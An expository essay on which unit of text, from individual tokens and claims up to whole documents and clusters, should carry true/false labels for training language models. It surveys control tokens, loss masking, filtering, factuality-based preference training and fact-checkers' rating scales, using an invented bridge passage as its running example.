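# What unit of text can carry a truth label for training language models

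## What a truth label is and what it can attach to

A truth label is a mark on a piece of training text that records whether the text is true, false, or something else, such as unknown, mixed or neither. Language models learn from text, and much of it is wrong. Many people have probably thought of labeling this text so that a model can learn the difference between true and false. Oleg Trott's *Recursion in AI is scary. But let's talk solutions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple version of the idea.

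Trott put the size of internet text at around a trillion words. Under the proposal, people label some of it true and some of it false, and whatever they never get to counts as unknown. The model trains on the text and the labels together. When somebody later asks the model to write, the software holds the label fixed at "true", so that the model produces the sort of text that used to come with that label. Trott expected the method to improve along with the models, since a more capable model would pick up more of the correlation between labels and text. (The post also argued for steering AI systems purely through their prompts, without rewards or punishments. That is a separate idea, and it drew much of the early pushback.)

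In a later thread, another LessWrong user, Brendan Long, doubted that anyone could produce perfectly labelled data in the quantities that training needs. Trott pointed back to the words "some of" and replied that the labels only have to cover enough text to teach the model the concept. This should not take long if the learning algorithm needs no more examples than a person does, which is a big assumption. Long accepted the correction and called the idea good in general, but raised a different problem: "individual tokens don't have truth values." A token is the small piece of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word, and a word such as "bridge" or "the" is neither true nor false on its own.

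Trott replied in *All of Oleg Trott's Comments + Replies* that a label could cover a paragraph instead. During training, a control token would precede each paragraph. Control tokens are special symbols, and the model learns to write differently after each one. There would be tokens for true, false, unknown and perhaps mixed. During generation, the software would insert the "true" token at the start and at every paragraph break. The same method could work for individual sentences.

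This answers the objection as Long phrased it, but leaves open which larger piece of text should carry the label. Trott offered paragraphs and sentences almost interchangeably. One reason the choice matters is that a paragraph labeled "mixed", the tentative fourth symbol, contains something true and something false, and the label doesn't show which part is which. Another commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, suggested sorting a web dataset into clusters of similar documents, then having a language model read a sample from each cluster and write a description that includes an estimate of how factual the cluster is. This scheme is much coarser, since one label would cover every document in a cluster. A truth label's unit is the piece of text it covers, and candidates range from such clusters through documents, paragraphs and sentences to a single claim within a sentence.

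### Why ordinary training does not separate true text from false

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens. The model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. Then it moves on, many billions of times over. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training pushes down the quantity

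−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. Truth does not enter the formula anywhere. A false sentence and a true one contribute to it in exactly the same way.

The Astral Codex Ten essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates the point with broken mirrors. A model that continues a sentence about breaking a mirror with seven years of bad luck has made no mistake, because its task is to predict how texts continue, and texts that begin this way often continue that way. If asked whether the superstition is true, the model may well answer no, since texts that raise that question tend to end with an author explaining that it isn't. As an invented example, suppose that the words "If you break a mirror, you will have" occur a hundred times in the training text, seventy times before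 "seven years of bad luck" and thirty times before "to buy a new one". The formula reaches its lowest value when the model gives the superstition a probability of about 0.7. If the superstition followed ninety times instead, the best probability would rise to 0.9, even though the superstition would still be false.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that statements in pretraining text have no true/false labels, so the model sees only positive examples of fluent language. It is hard to learn to tell valid statements from invalid ones without any examples labeled as invalid.

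A pretrained model does have some information about reliability. One LessWrong commenter, johnswentworth, made a similar objection to Trott. Internet text about why there are infinitely many primes is mostly correct, so a model that imitates it will mostly be correct too. But nobody knows how to build a working fusion power plant, so any blueprint for one on the internet is fictional or wrong, and a good predictor will continue it with more of the same. On this argument, a better predictor gets better at recognising which texts are fiction, and uses what it has learned to imitate them with better fiction.

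Some researchers try to extract that information without labelling any training text by hand. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes methods for eliciting accurate answers from a pretrained model without ground-truth labels. One of them, internal coherence maximization, annotates a dataset by searching for a set of true/false labels that fit together logically. If methods like this become dependable, human labels will matter less, but someone will still have to decide what counts as an item in the dataset.

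Labels would also leave some errors in place. In OpenAI's comparison, an algorithm can learn to sort millions of labelled pet photos into cats and dogs, but if each photo is labelled with the pet's birthday, even a very good algorithm will keep making errors, because birthdays follow no pattern. Rare, arbitrary facts in text follow no pattern either. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post of the same name, argues that training would produce errors even if the training data contained none. So a truth label can help with falsehoods that a model picks up by imitation, but it can't supply a fact that the text hardly mentions.

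After pretraining, developers train the model further, often with human ratings of its answers. This stage should remove many of the remaining falsehoods, but it does so imperfectly. OpenAI blames scoring systems that reward a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance, and *Three Concrete Challenges* notes that models can also end up writing false claims that human raters like.

### What sort of thing can be true or false

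Long's remark about tokens touches on an old philosophical question about what kinds of things can be true or false. Philosophers call these things truth-bearers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* lists eleven candidates, including beliefs, theories and doctrines, followed by "etc." Only a few of them matter for labelling text.

A sentence is a string of words that many people can say or write. If Greg and Molly both say "I am hungry", they use the same sentence. An utterance is the event of somebody using a sentence at a particular time and place, so Greg and Molly produce two utterances. The example comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals*, which counts acts of writing as utterances too. The article also has a case that fits web text rather well. Someone writes "I will return at 2:30" on a sticky note, puts it on an office door,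 and a week later puts up the same note again. There is one piece of writing and there are two utterances, and the person may get back on time in only one of the two weeks. (Philosophers call the ink on the note a "token" of the sentence, which is an unlucky clash with the tokens of language models.)

A proposition is what someone asserts with a sentence, apart from the particular words. "Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun" and its French and Czech translations all express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on propositions stipulates that they are what different people can believe or hope in common, and that they are the primary bearers of truth and falsity.

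The argument for propositions starts from a problem with calling sentences themselves true or false. If Jack likes chocolate and Jill does not, the sentence "I like chocolate" would be both. Tying truth to each concrete instance of the sentence removes the contradiction but leaves too few truths. A deck of cards has about 8×10⁶⁷ possible orders, and nobody will ever write a sentence describing each one. This objection doesn't matter to an annotator, who only labels text that exists. Propositions have a more practical problem, which is that it is often unclear whether two sentences express the same proposition or merely similar ones. An annotator who rewrites a sentence to check it has to decide whether the new sentence still expresses the same proposition.

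A labelling project probably doesn't have to settle much of the dispute over what kind of thing can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006, revised 2025) observes that the usual candidates are all meaningful, and so can all make claims about what the world is like. Recent debates about truth have therefore focused less on choosing among them. A labelling project can do the same, provided the annotator knows what the words mean in each case.

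For practical work, the most useful notion is the claim, which is one assertion about the world that somebody can check. A claim can be part of a sentence, so "Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun and has rings" contains two. A claim is close to a proposition, except that somebody has asserted it in the text and evidence could count for or against it.

Plenty of text contains no claim. "Who won the World Series in 1951?" is neither true nor false, and nor is "Please close the window." Philosophers also disagree about whether some ordinary declarative sentences have truth values, including predictions, moral judgements and sentences about things that do not exist, such as the present king of France. Aristotle considered the idea that "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is not yet either true or false, while Quine and others replied that we reason with predictions all the time and could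 not do so if they had no truth values. Trott's symbols do not obviously cover any of these cases. "Unknown" would have to cover both sentences that nobody has checked and questions, which have no truth value to check, and this is a reason to add "neither" to the list.

### Speaker, time and place

Even an ordinary declarative sentence may lack a truth value without context. "It is raining" could be true in Vancouver and false in Sacramento at noon on January 15, 2000, because it expresses a different proposition in each city. An annotator who finds the sentence on an undated page by an unknown author would need the city, date and hour to determine from weather records whether it was true.

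The standard account of such sentences comes from the philosopher David Kaplan, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* lays it out in detail. An indexical is a word whose reference can shift from one context to another, like "I", "here", "now" or "yesterday". Kaplan gave such words two kinds of meaning. The character of "I" is the fixed rule that it refers to whoever is speaking. Its content is the person whom the rule picks out on a given occasion. The route from words to truth value then has two steps:

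- sentence + context (speaker, time, place) → proposition
- proposition + the way the world is → true or false

An annotator who has only the sentence is stuck before the first arrow.

In Kaplan's logic, "I am here now" is true in every context, because every context has a speaker who is at the place of the context at the time of the context. But the proposition it expresses is contingent. If Mary says it in Paris, the proposition is that Mary is in Paris at that moment, and she could have stayed at home. An annotator could correctly label the sentence true without knowing who wrote it, or where or when, but a model could not learn from that label where anyone was.

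The time that "now" refers to is harder to determine in recorded words, and training text consists of recorded words. "I am not here now" should be false whenever anyone says it, but it seems to be true on an answering machine. On a postcard that reports rain in Venice "right now", "now" refers to the time of writing. In a will containing the words "if my lawyer is reading this, I am now dead", it refers to the time of reading. So neither the time of writing nor the time of reading is right for every document. Philosophers have proposed various solutions. Alexandru Radulescu suggests that the writer sets a condition, such as "when someone reads this", and the reference of "now" is fixed once the condition is met. A date stamp on a page therefore does not always settle what "now" means there, and the annotator also has to work out how the author expected people to read the text.

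Philosophers disagree about how far this dependence on context extends. Some think it includes tense, adjectives such as "tall" and "local", and phrases such as "every student". Kent Bach and Scott Soames disagree, holding that "Every student has a pencil" always strictly means that every student in the universe has one, even when a teacher uses it to assert something about one class. On their view, an annotator who labelled strict meanings would have to mark the teacher's remark false even if everyone in the class had a pencil. Both sides agree about what the teacher was asserting, so the assertion is the sensible thing to label.

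Philosophers also disagree about whether a proposition's truth value can change over time. Many hold that it can't, so "The shop is open" expresses a new proposition each day. Kaplan allowed one proposition to be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. On either view, a truth label on a present-tense sentence needs a date.

### The Arden bridge

An invented passage will serve as the test case for each way of labelling:

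> The Arden bridge opened in 1932 and is 400 metres long. 'It will fall within ten years,' the mayor told reporters. That was a brilliant forecast. If the bridge had been built of wood, the fire of 1950 would have destroyed it. In Lena Holt's novel the bridge walks across the river at night.

We assume that the bridge opened in 1932, is 300 metres long and still stands. We also assume that the mayor said the words in quotation marks and that Holt's novel contains the scene.

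An annotator could treat the passage as one short document, one paragraph, five sentences, or some larger number of claims. Several of the sentences depend on others for their meaning. The mayor's "it" refers to the bridge only because the opening sentence mentions one, and "Brilliant forecast" does not identify any forecast by itself. "Within ten years" counts from the day the mayor spoke, which the passage does not give.

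## How a label enters training and which unit each method needs

Whether a unit is worth labelling depends partly on what the training program can do with the label. A program that keeps or deletes whole documents can't directly use a label on "is 400 metres long" in the Arden bridge passage, but one that adjusts a model token by token can, provided someone specifies which tokens the label covers.

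Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, listed early proposals for changing the text that a model learns to imitate. Developers could filter the text for accuracy, or give textbooks, academic papers and legal texts more weight than unreliable material. They could include annotations of how truthful a text is, either made for the purpose or collected from social media users who flag false posts. They could also add maps, sensor readings and database entries that bear on whether a statement is true. The annotation proposal doesn't specify a unit, and the methods researchers have tried since then differ a lot in the unit they use.

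### Filtering and reweighting

To filter a dataset, a developer scores each document and deletes the ones that score too low. Reweighting keeps every document but changes how much each one counts in the training loss. For example, a textbook might count three times as much as usual and a page from a gossip site half as much.

Both methods usually act on documents, but the scores can come from something smaller. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared several ways of using automatic scores during pretraining. For filtering, they scored each sentence or line and kept a document only if the average of those scores exceeded a threshold *t*:

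(R(x¹) + R(x²) + … + R(xⁿ)) / n > t

where R(xⁱ) is the score of segment i. This is an aggregation rule, meaning a rule that turns the labels of small units into one label or score for a larger unit. Suppose a document has twenty sentences, one of them false, and a true sentence scores 1 and a false one 0. The average is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9 the model trains on the false sentence as if nobody had labelled it, and with a threshold of 0.97 it loses nineteen true sentences.

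Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this sort of waste while trying to keep medical knowledge out of a model and preserve its knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens removed less knowledge of biology than filtering documents. The gap between the two methods was large in their biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered text needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the token-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered one.

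That is decent evidence for small units, but medical content is easier to detect than falsehood. A classifier can often recognise a medical word from the words around it, but nothing around "400" shows that the bridge is 300 metres long.

Reweighting can act on sentences too. One method Korbak and colleagues tested multiplies each segment's contribution by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β controls how strongly the score matters. This method improved the model's output only slightly and noticeably damaged its general abilities.

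### Control tokens before each segment

Trott proposed putting a control token before each paragraph or sentence. Korbak and colleagues had already tested a very similar method, called conditional training, using scores for other properties instead of truth labels.

Their program put a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence of prose or every line of code. The token was "good" if the segment's score reached a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The scores came from software:

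- For toxicity, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, and a lower probability meant a higher score.
- For personal data, a detector counted items such as names, phone numbers and email addresses per character.
- For code style, a checker counted violations of PEP8, the style guide for the programming language Python, per character.

In the last two cases the threshold was zero, so a single phone number made a sentence "bad". The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The researchers then drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same software.

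Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the samples to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. For personal data, the score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout and 0.0018 when the model trained normally for the first half and with control tokens only in the second. For code style, filtering produced cleaner code than conditional training. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on general language tests but did worse on a programming test.

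Earlier work put one control token before a whole document, but Korbak and colleagues found that putting a token before each segment worked substantially better.

The paper lists falsehoods among the things people don't want from a model, but none of its tasks involves them. Insults and phone numbers can be spotted from the sentence alone, but a false length looks just like a true one, so no simple detector can supply the labels. Code style is a slightly closer comparison, because whether a line breaks a PEP8 rule can depend on earlier lines, much as the truth of "That was a brilliant forecast" depends on which forecast the author meant.

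A control token also covers everything up to the next one. The opening sentence of the Arden passage contains a true claim about the date and a false one about the length. If one false claim gives the whole sentence a "false" label, the model learns the correct date as an example of false text. A second token before "and is 400 metres long" would separate the two claims, but that phrase has no subject of its own. Control tokens therefore suit continuous stretches of text, but the words that make up a claim are often separated by other words.

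Trott's suggestion that only some of the text needs labels looks plausible here. Korbak and colleagues left the token off a random 1% of sentences, which slightly helped general ability, and they cite later work on the PaLM 2 model that got good toxicity results with control tokens on only a fraction of the data. (Whether the same holds for truth is another matter, since the model would have to pick up a much less obvious pattern.)

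Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) object in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that control tokens still train the model to produce the unwanted text, though only after the "bad" token. Anyone with the model's files can supply that token. This seems less alarming for truth labels than for toxic text, although the model still learns to write falsehoods.

The model may also learn to write the control tokens. The conditional training formula includes them among the tokens to predict, so a model trained with truth labels would learn to guess when an author is about to say something false. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that saw a special "quarantine" token throughout a later stage of training but were never trained to predict it. These models were markedly safer than otherwise identical ones that learned to predict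 the token. Nobody has a good explanation for this yet.

### Leaving false spans out of the loss

The pretraining formula adds up one term per token, so a developer can simply drop some of the terms. Give each token a weight wᵢ, and training pushes down

−[w₁ log p(x₁) + w₂ log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + wₙ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The loss is a weighted sum over the tokens in the text. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary pretraining. If a token's weight is 0, the model is not trained to predict that token, which is called loss masking.

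Developers already use masking routinely. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the user's prompt a weight of 0 and the response a weight of 1, because the model only has to write the response (*Token Cleaning*, 2025). *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) used masking to address factual errors without any truth labels. In its example, a model wrote the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", where the mistake comes after "is". The method masks the first part of every sentence, for instance the first half, so that training concentrates on the later part, where such mistakes tend to occur.

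With truth labels, the program could mask only what is false. In the Arden passage, it could give "400" a weight of 0 and still train on the correct date. This span is the smallest unit so far, and the annotator has to choose it as well as a label. The words "The Arden bridge" belong to both the true claim and the false one, so masking every word of the false claim would also mask the subject of the true one.

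*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points out that masking a token removes it as a prediction target but leaves it as context for later tokens. If the passage went on to call the bridge the longest in the county, the model would still learn to predict that remark from the false length.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows both effects. They fine-tuned a model on profiles of invented authors, with the authors' names masked, and then asked it questions about those authors. The model wrote one of the names in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same text. It answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% with no fine-tuning. So masking largely stopped the model from writing the names, but the model still learned from the sentences around them. When the masked span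 is false, a developer wants the first effect, but the second could either be useful or spread the error.

Masking "400" also doesn't teach the model "300". Wang and colleagues tried a stronger version, unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the flagged tokens. It doesn't supply the right answer either, and bad labels do more harm with it than with masking. In their toxicity experiments, they applied it only to sentences that were definitely toxic, because penalising the doubtful ones slightly degraded the model.

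Another option is to hide the flagged tokens from the model. Rathi and Radford tested this by replacing them with a placeholder, so the model could neither learn to predict them nor read them as context. The drawback is that this leaves gaps in the training text.

### Preferences between whole responses

After pretraining, developers can label the model's outputs instead of the pretraining text. Evans and colleagues suggested having people carefully judge whether a model's statements are true or false, and rewarding the model accordingly. They warned that people will sometimes mark a false statement as true, out of malice or because the subject is hard.

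Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, replaced the people with software. For each prompt, such as a request for a short biography, their method works like this:

1. The model writes several responses, ten per person in the biography experiment.
2. Another model extracts the claims from each response.
3. The software gives each claim a truthfulness score. One version checks whether Wikipedia supports the claim. The other turns the claim into a question, has a model answer it twenty times, and uses the share of answers that agree with the most common one.
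4. It averages the scores within each response.
5. It compares every pair of responses to the same prompt and prefers the one with the higher average.

Ten responses make 45 pairs, minus any ties. The pairs go into direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that minimises

−log σ(β [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

Here A is the preferred response and B is the other, p is the probability the model now gives a response, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. In effect, training makes all of A more likely relative to all of B.

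Suppose response A makes two claims and both are true, while response B makes ten and nine are true. The averages are 1.0 and 0.9, so A ranks higher. Training then pushes the model away from B, including its nine true claims. Over many such pairs, the model can learn to make fewer claims. It could drop its low-confidence claims, which may be what the developer wanted, but it could also drop claims that would probably have been true.

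The published results show that this doesn't always happen. With the Wikipedia check, a version of Llama 2 went from 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect facts per biography to 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect. With the confidence scores, incorrect facts fell to 2.1, but correct ones also fell, to 11.3.

### Other ways of adding up the claims

Later methods use aggregation rules other than averaging. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a whole response a reward of 1 if a search finds nothing that contradicts it, and 0 otherwise, so a response with one contradicted claim gets the same reward as a response with ten.

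*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tries to stop short answers from winning by default. If a response makes T claims and F of them have support, its reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers it to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The middle term rewards detail. The judge is a language model that checks quality and relevance, and λ and μ set how much each part matters.

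*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty ε from the reward for every claim. A true claim therefore adds 1 − ε and a false one subtracts ε, provided that the answer meets conditions on format and relevance. Adding a claim with probability q of being true changes the expected reward by q − ε, so the model should include it whenever q is greater than ε. The developer can set this threshold by choosing ε.

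*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both the share of an answer's claims that are true and the share of relevant facts that the answer covers. The second measure requires someone to decide which facts a good answer should contain, a separate task from labelling its claims.

The two invented responses score as follows under the rules. The score in the coverage row is the harmonic mean of the two shares, assuming a list of ten relevant facts that includes every true claim.

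| Rule | A: 2 of 2 true | B: 9 of 10 true | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the claims | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
| All or nothing | 1 | 0 | A |
| F/(T + 1), without the other terms | 0.67 | 0.82 | B |
| Price of 0.5 per claim | 1.0 | 4.0 | B |
| Truth and coverage combined | 0.33 | 0.90 | B |

The claim labels are identical in every row, but the model would learn to write A in two cases and B in three.

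The rules also treat missing evidence differently. Suppose a response includes the claim that workers painted the bridge green in 1961, and no source mentions it. The claim passes the all-or-nothing test because nothing contradicts it, but a rule that counts supported claims treats it the same as a false one. A project with an "unknown" label therefore has to decide how to score it.

It is rather doubtful how much these methods improve factuality. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five of them on one 8-billion-parameter base model and tested them all the same way. Almost none of the results were significantly better than the untrained model's, and the main exceptions were a very small gain and an artefact of extremely short answers.

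One of the five, FLAME, ranks responses by the share of claims with support, much as Tian and colleagues did. Biographies from the trained model contained 23.5 claims on average instead of 27.6, and the share with support did not improve. Another method, FAITH, trains models on questions with short answers. The resulting model's biographies averaged only 0.6 claims, but an averaging rule would rank it first because it had the highest share of supported claims of any model in the biography test.

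Rewarding a model for making more claims created a different problem, which was irrelevant filler. The reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* counts true claims even if they have little to do with the question, and the judge's term was too weak to prevent this. In the reproduction, 36% of that model's biographies contained such filler. Scores also depended on how the researchers handled responses with no claims. On one test, FAITH scored 0.101 when they counted these responses as zero and 0.781 when they excluded them.

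The reproduction used smaller training budgets than the original papers, about a tenth of the original number of steps in one case, so longer training might give better results.

### Rewards for claims, sentences and tokens

Even with a sensible aggregation rule, a single score for a whole response doesn't identify which parts of the response led to it. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using sentence labels twice. An annotating model marks each sentence correct or incorrect, and the response with the larger share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one. Training then ignores the incorrect sentences in the preferred response and the correct sentences in the other.

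In the earlier example, with one claim per sentence, B would still lose to A. But training would lower the probability of only B's one false sentence and leave the nine true ones alone.

Gu and colleagues tested the method on questions about topics absent from this training. The original model wrote 461 correct and 476 incorrect sentences (49.2% correct). After ordinary DPO, it wrote about 447 correct and 206 incorrect (68.4%), and after the masked version, about 548 correct and 161 incorrect (77.5%). The increase in correct sentences with masking would be expected if ordinary DPO had been penalizing true content along with false.

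The same model labelled the training data and graded these answers, so the gain may be overstated. Under a separate grading method, masking raised the score only from 23.4% to 25.6%. On biographies, correct facts per response fell from 16.8 to 12.2 and incorrect ones from 31.6 to 15.2, so training still encouraged the model to say less.

Other methods work at the level of tokens. *Think Through Uncertainty* has the model state a confidence for each claim, and applies the factuality reward only to the tokens of the claims so that it doesn't affect the confidence figures. But the reward is a single total for the whole answer, so a false claim also lowers the reward for the true claims around it.

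*BALTO* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLFH, that splits a response into atomic claims and converts their labels into rewards for individual tokens. *BALTO* argues that labelling small units is not enough, because the size of each token's update may still depend on the score of the whole response. Its own method penalises tokens that carry a false fact, rewards those that carry a true one, and balances the penalties and rewards within each response. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses an entity, such as a name, as the unit. Small classifiers use the model's internal activity to find where each entity begins and ends and to predict whether the model made it up.

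These methods need a rule for spreading a claim's label over its tokens, which is the reverse of the aggregation problem. If "the Arden bridge is 400 metres long" is false, penalizing "400" seems reasonable, but penalizing "bridge" would teach the model something wrong.

### Judging factuality during pretraining

Rewards of this kind came only after pretraining until January 2026, when Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta used them during pretraining in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. Their method cuts ordinary training documents into chunks of 128 tokens. At each step, the model reads the document so far and writes sixteen possible versions of the next chunk. A larger model labels each version "no hallucination", "possible hallucination" or "definite hallucination", for a reward of 1, 0.5 or 0. The program adds a score for general quality and trains the model to prefer the best version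 to the worst.

The unit is a chunk of 128 tokens, which is about the length of a paragraph but can begin or end in the middle of a sentence. Under the aggregation rule in its instructions, the judge should use the "definite" label if the chunk contains clear factual errors, and should not count unusual but plausible story events as errors.

The researchers applied the factuality version to an already pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its average score on a set of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after further ordinary pretraining. This is the most direct evidence so far that truth judgements can help during pretraining. The reward also included the quality score, so the truth judgements may not account for the whole gain.

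The labels, however, go on the model's writing. The method treats the human text as accurate, which saves the work of labelling it. The judge uses that text as its main reference, together with its general knowledge. If the Arden bridge is 300 metres long but the next human chunk says 400, the judge could mark the model's correct figure of 300 as a hallucination.

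## Labelling documents, paragraphs and sentences

Documents, paragraphs and sentences are the obvious units to try first because software can find them from formatting alone. A web page or a file is a document, a line break usually ends a paragraph, and a full stop usually ends a sentence, although abbreviations and lists cause some trouble. But writers don't separate their true claims from their false ones, so any of these units can be a mixed passage, one that contains both.

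### How often a unit is mixed

Suppose that each claim in a text is true with probability 0.95, and that errors are independent, so one false claim doesn't make another more likely. A unit with n claims is then wholly true with probability 0.95ⁿ:

| Unit | Claims | Probability that all are true | True claims in units with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2 | 0.90 | 49% |
| Paragraph | 10 | 0.60 | 88% |
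| Document | 100 | 0.006 | 95% |

The last column gives the share of true claims in units that contain at least one false claim. If annotators labelled every such unit false, 40% of paragraphs would get the label, even though 88% of the claims in those paragraphs would be true. All but about one in 170 documents would also be labelled false, so document labels would teach a model almost nothing.

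Errors in real text are probably not independent. A careless author makes many of them, and one error can lead to another, as when someone who gets a bridge's length wrong then wrongly calls it the longest in the county. If the average error rate stays at 5%, but is 1% in nine documents out of ten and 41% in the tenth, the probability that a unit is wholly true rises to 0.92 for a sentence, 0.81 for a paragraph and 0.33 for a document. In the extreme case, where 5% of documents contain only false claims and the rest contain none, one label per document would be as good as one per claim.

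The case for large units depends heavily on how much errors cluster. They may not cluster very tightly, since Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) note in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* that false content typically comes mixed with truthful information. Before choosing a unit, a project could measure the clustering in its own data by checking every claim in a small sample of documents.

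### Documents

Labelling whole documents covers the most text per decision. The annotator also has all the available context, including the title, the date and what words like "it" and "that" refer to, and can often tell whether the document is a novel or a news report.

To certify a 100-claim document as wholly true, an annotator has to check every claim. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an annotator who checks them in order and stops at the first false one will check about 20 on average. The other 80 or so then get a "false" label without anyone checking them.

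The alternative is to judge the document as a whole. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles and rated each one as true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, and for 8.7% they chose three different ones. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Facebook supplied the articles, which its software had selected partly because they seemed likely to be false or misleading, so ordinary web pages might be easier to label. But the categories didn't include "mixed", so a checker had to fit a largely accurate article with one inaccurate claim into one of the other four.

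Overall judgements can be collected cheaply from laypeople. Allen and colleagues also asked 1,128 Americans to rate the articles' accuracy from the headline and opening alone. The average rating from a group of eight people who also saw the publisher's name correlated with the fact-checkers' average rating at 0.58, not significantly below the 0.62 correlation between individual fact-checkers. Given one article that the fact-checkers had mostly rated true and one that they had not, a group of 26 would rate the first higher 86% of the time.

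This is impressive for people who did no research, but the result is about headlines. The researchers preferred headlines partly because most social media users read no further. A language model is trained on the whole article, which can contain several errors even when the headline is accurate.

Some labelling schemes use units even larger than a document. Allen and colleagues consider rating whole publishers, but object that one outlet's articles vary too much in quality for its rating to classify them reliably. People also tend to distrust publishers they haven't heard of, which penalises accurate outlets that are new or specialised. Helm-Burger proposed using clusters of similar documents. Quality would probably vary too much within these as well, although a language model that reads samples from each cluster should be less influenced by how well known a source is.

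### Paragraphs and rules for mixed passages

A paragraph keeps much of the useful context, since pronouns often refer to something a sentence or two earlier, and it suits the control tokens that Trott proposed. However, paragraphs vary by author from a single line to a full page, so one label can cover two claims or thirty. Among paragraphs with ten claims and independent errors, about 40% contain both true and false claims, and the project needs a rule for labelling them.

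One rule is to label a text false if any part of it is false. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) uses this rule to reduce fact-checkers' many verdicts to two. It counts "mixture" as false, on the grounds that a statement with both true and false elements is inaccurate overall. Under this rule, a "false" label is much less informative than a "true" one, because most of a typical mixed paragraph is true. Training with control tokens would therefore put a lot of accurate text after the "false" token, and the model might not learn much difference between the "false" and "true" tokens.

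The same mapping also turns "unproven" into false. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI systems answer questions about the news, instead labels a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it. Its fact-checkers label all other claims true, even when the evidence is ambiguous. A claim that nobody can confirm would therefore be false in one dataset and true in the other. Both projects used only two labels, and adding an "unknown" label would avoid the problem.

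A *majority rule* gives a passage the label that most of its claims would get. At an error rate of 5%, fewer than one ten-claim paragraph in 10,000 would have as many false claims as true ones, so nearly every paragraph would be labelled true and the labels would be useless except for picking out very bad text. The rule also gives a middle initial the same weight as the paragraph's main point. In *FACTors*, Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to majority votes among fact-checkers who have examined the same claim. They point out that a simple majority treats all the fact-checkers as equally credible and equally thorough.

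A *graded score* is a number, such as the share of a passage's claims that are true, or a place on a scale. It preserves more information than a yes or no, and a training program can use it to weight the passage. But to calculate a share, an annotator has to find and check every claim first, and averaging the resulting claim labels discards most of their value. The annotator can instead estimate the score by eye, which is closer to what professional fact-checkers do.

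*Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) sorts fact-checkers' verdicts into true, false, partly false and unratable. A separate label like "partly false" keeps the true and false categories clean, which seems an advantage for training. Like Trott's "mixed" token, it doesn't show where the error is. It also suits short passages better than long ones, since under the independence assumption about 99% of 100-claim documents would be mixed.

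### The rating scales of professional fact-checkers

Fact-checking organisations have had to deal with partly true statements for years, and most of them use ratings. PolitiFact, an American site that checks political statements, has a six-level scale that Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, defines roughly as follows:

- True: accurate, with nothing significant missing.
- Mostly True: accurate, but in need of clarification or more information.
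- Half True: partly accurate, but missing important details or taking things out of context.
- Mostly False: some truth, but ignoring critical facts that would change the impression.
- False: not accurate.
- Pants on Fire: not accurate, and ridiculous as well.

When a statement makes several factual assertions, PolitiFact's staff look at the assertions and then rate the statement's overall accuracy. They have no published formula for this. A writer recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides.

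*The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker rates statements from one Pinocchio, for omissions and exaggerations without outright falsehoods, to four, for "whoppers". True statements get a Geppetto checkmark. Snopes has five levels from True to False, plus special categories such as "miscaptioned" and "satire". It uses the middle level, *Mixture*, only for claims that have significant elements of both truth and falsity and that no other rating would fairly describe.

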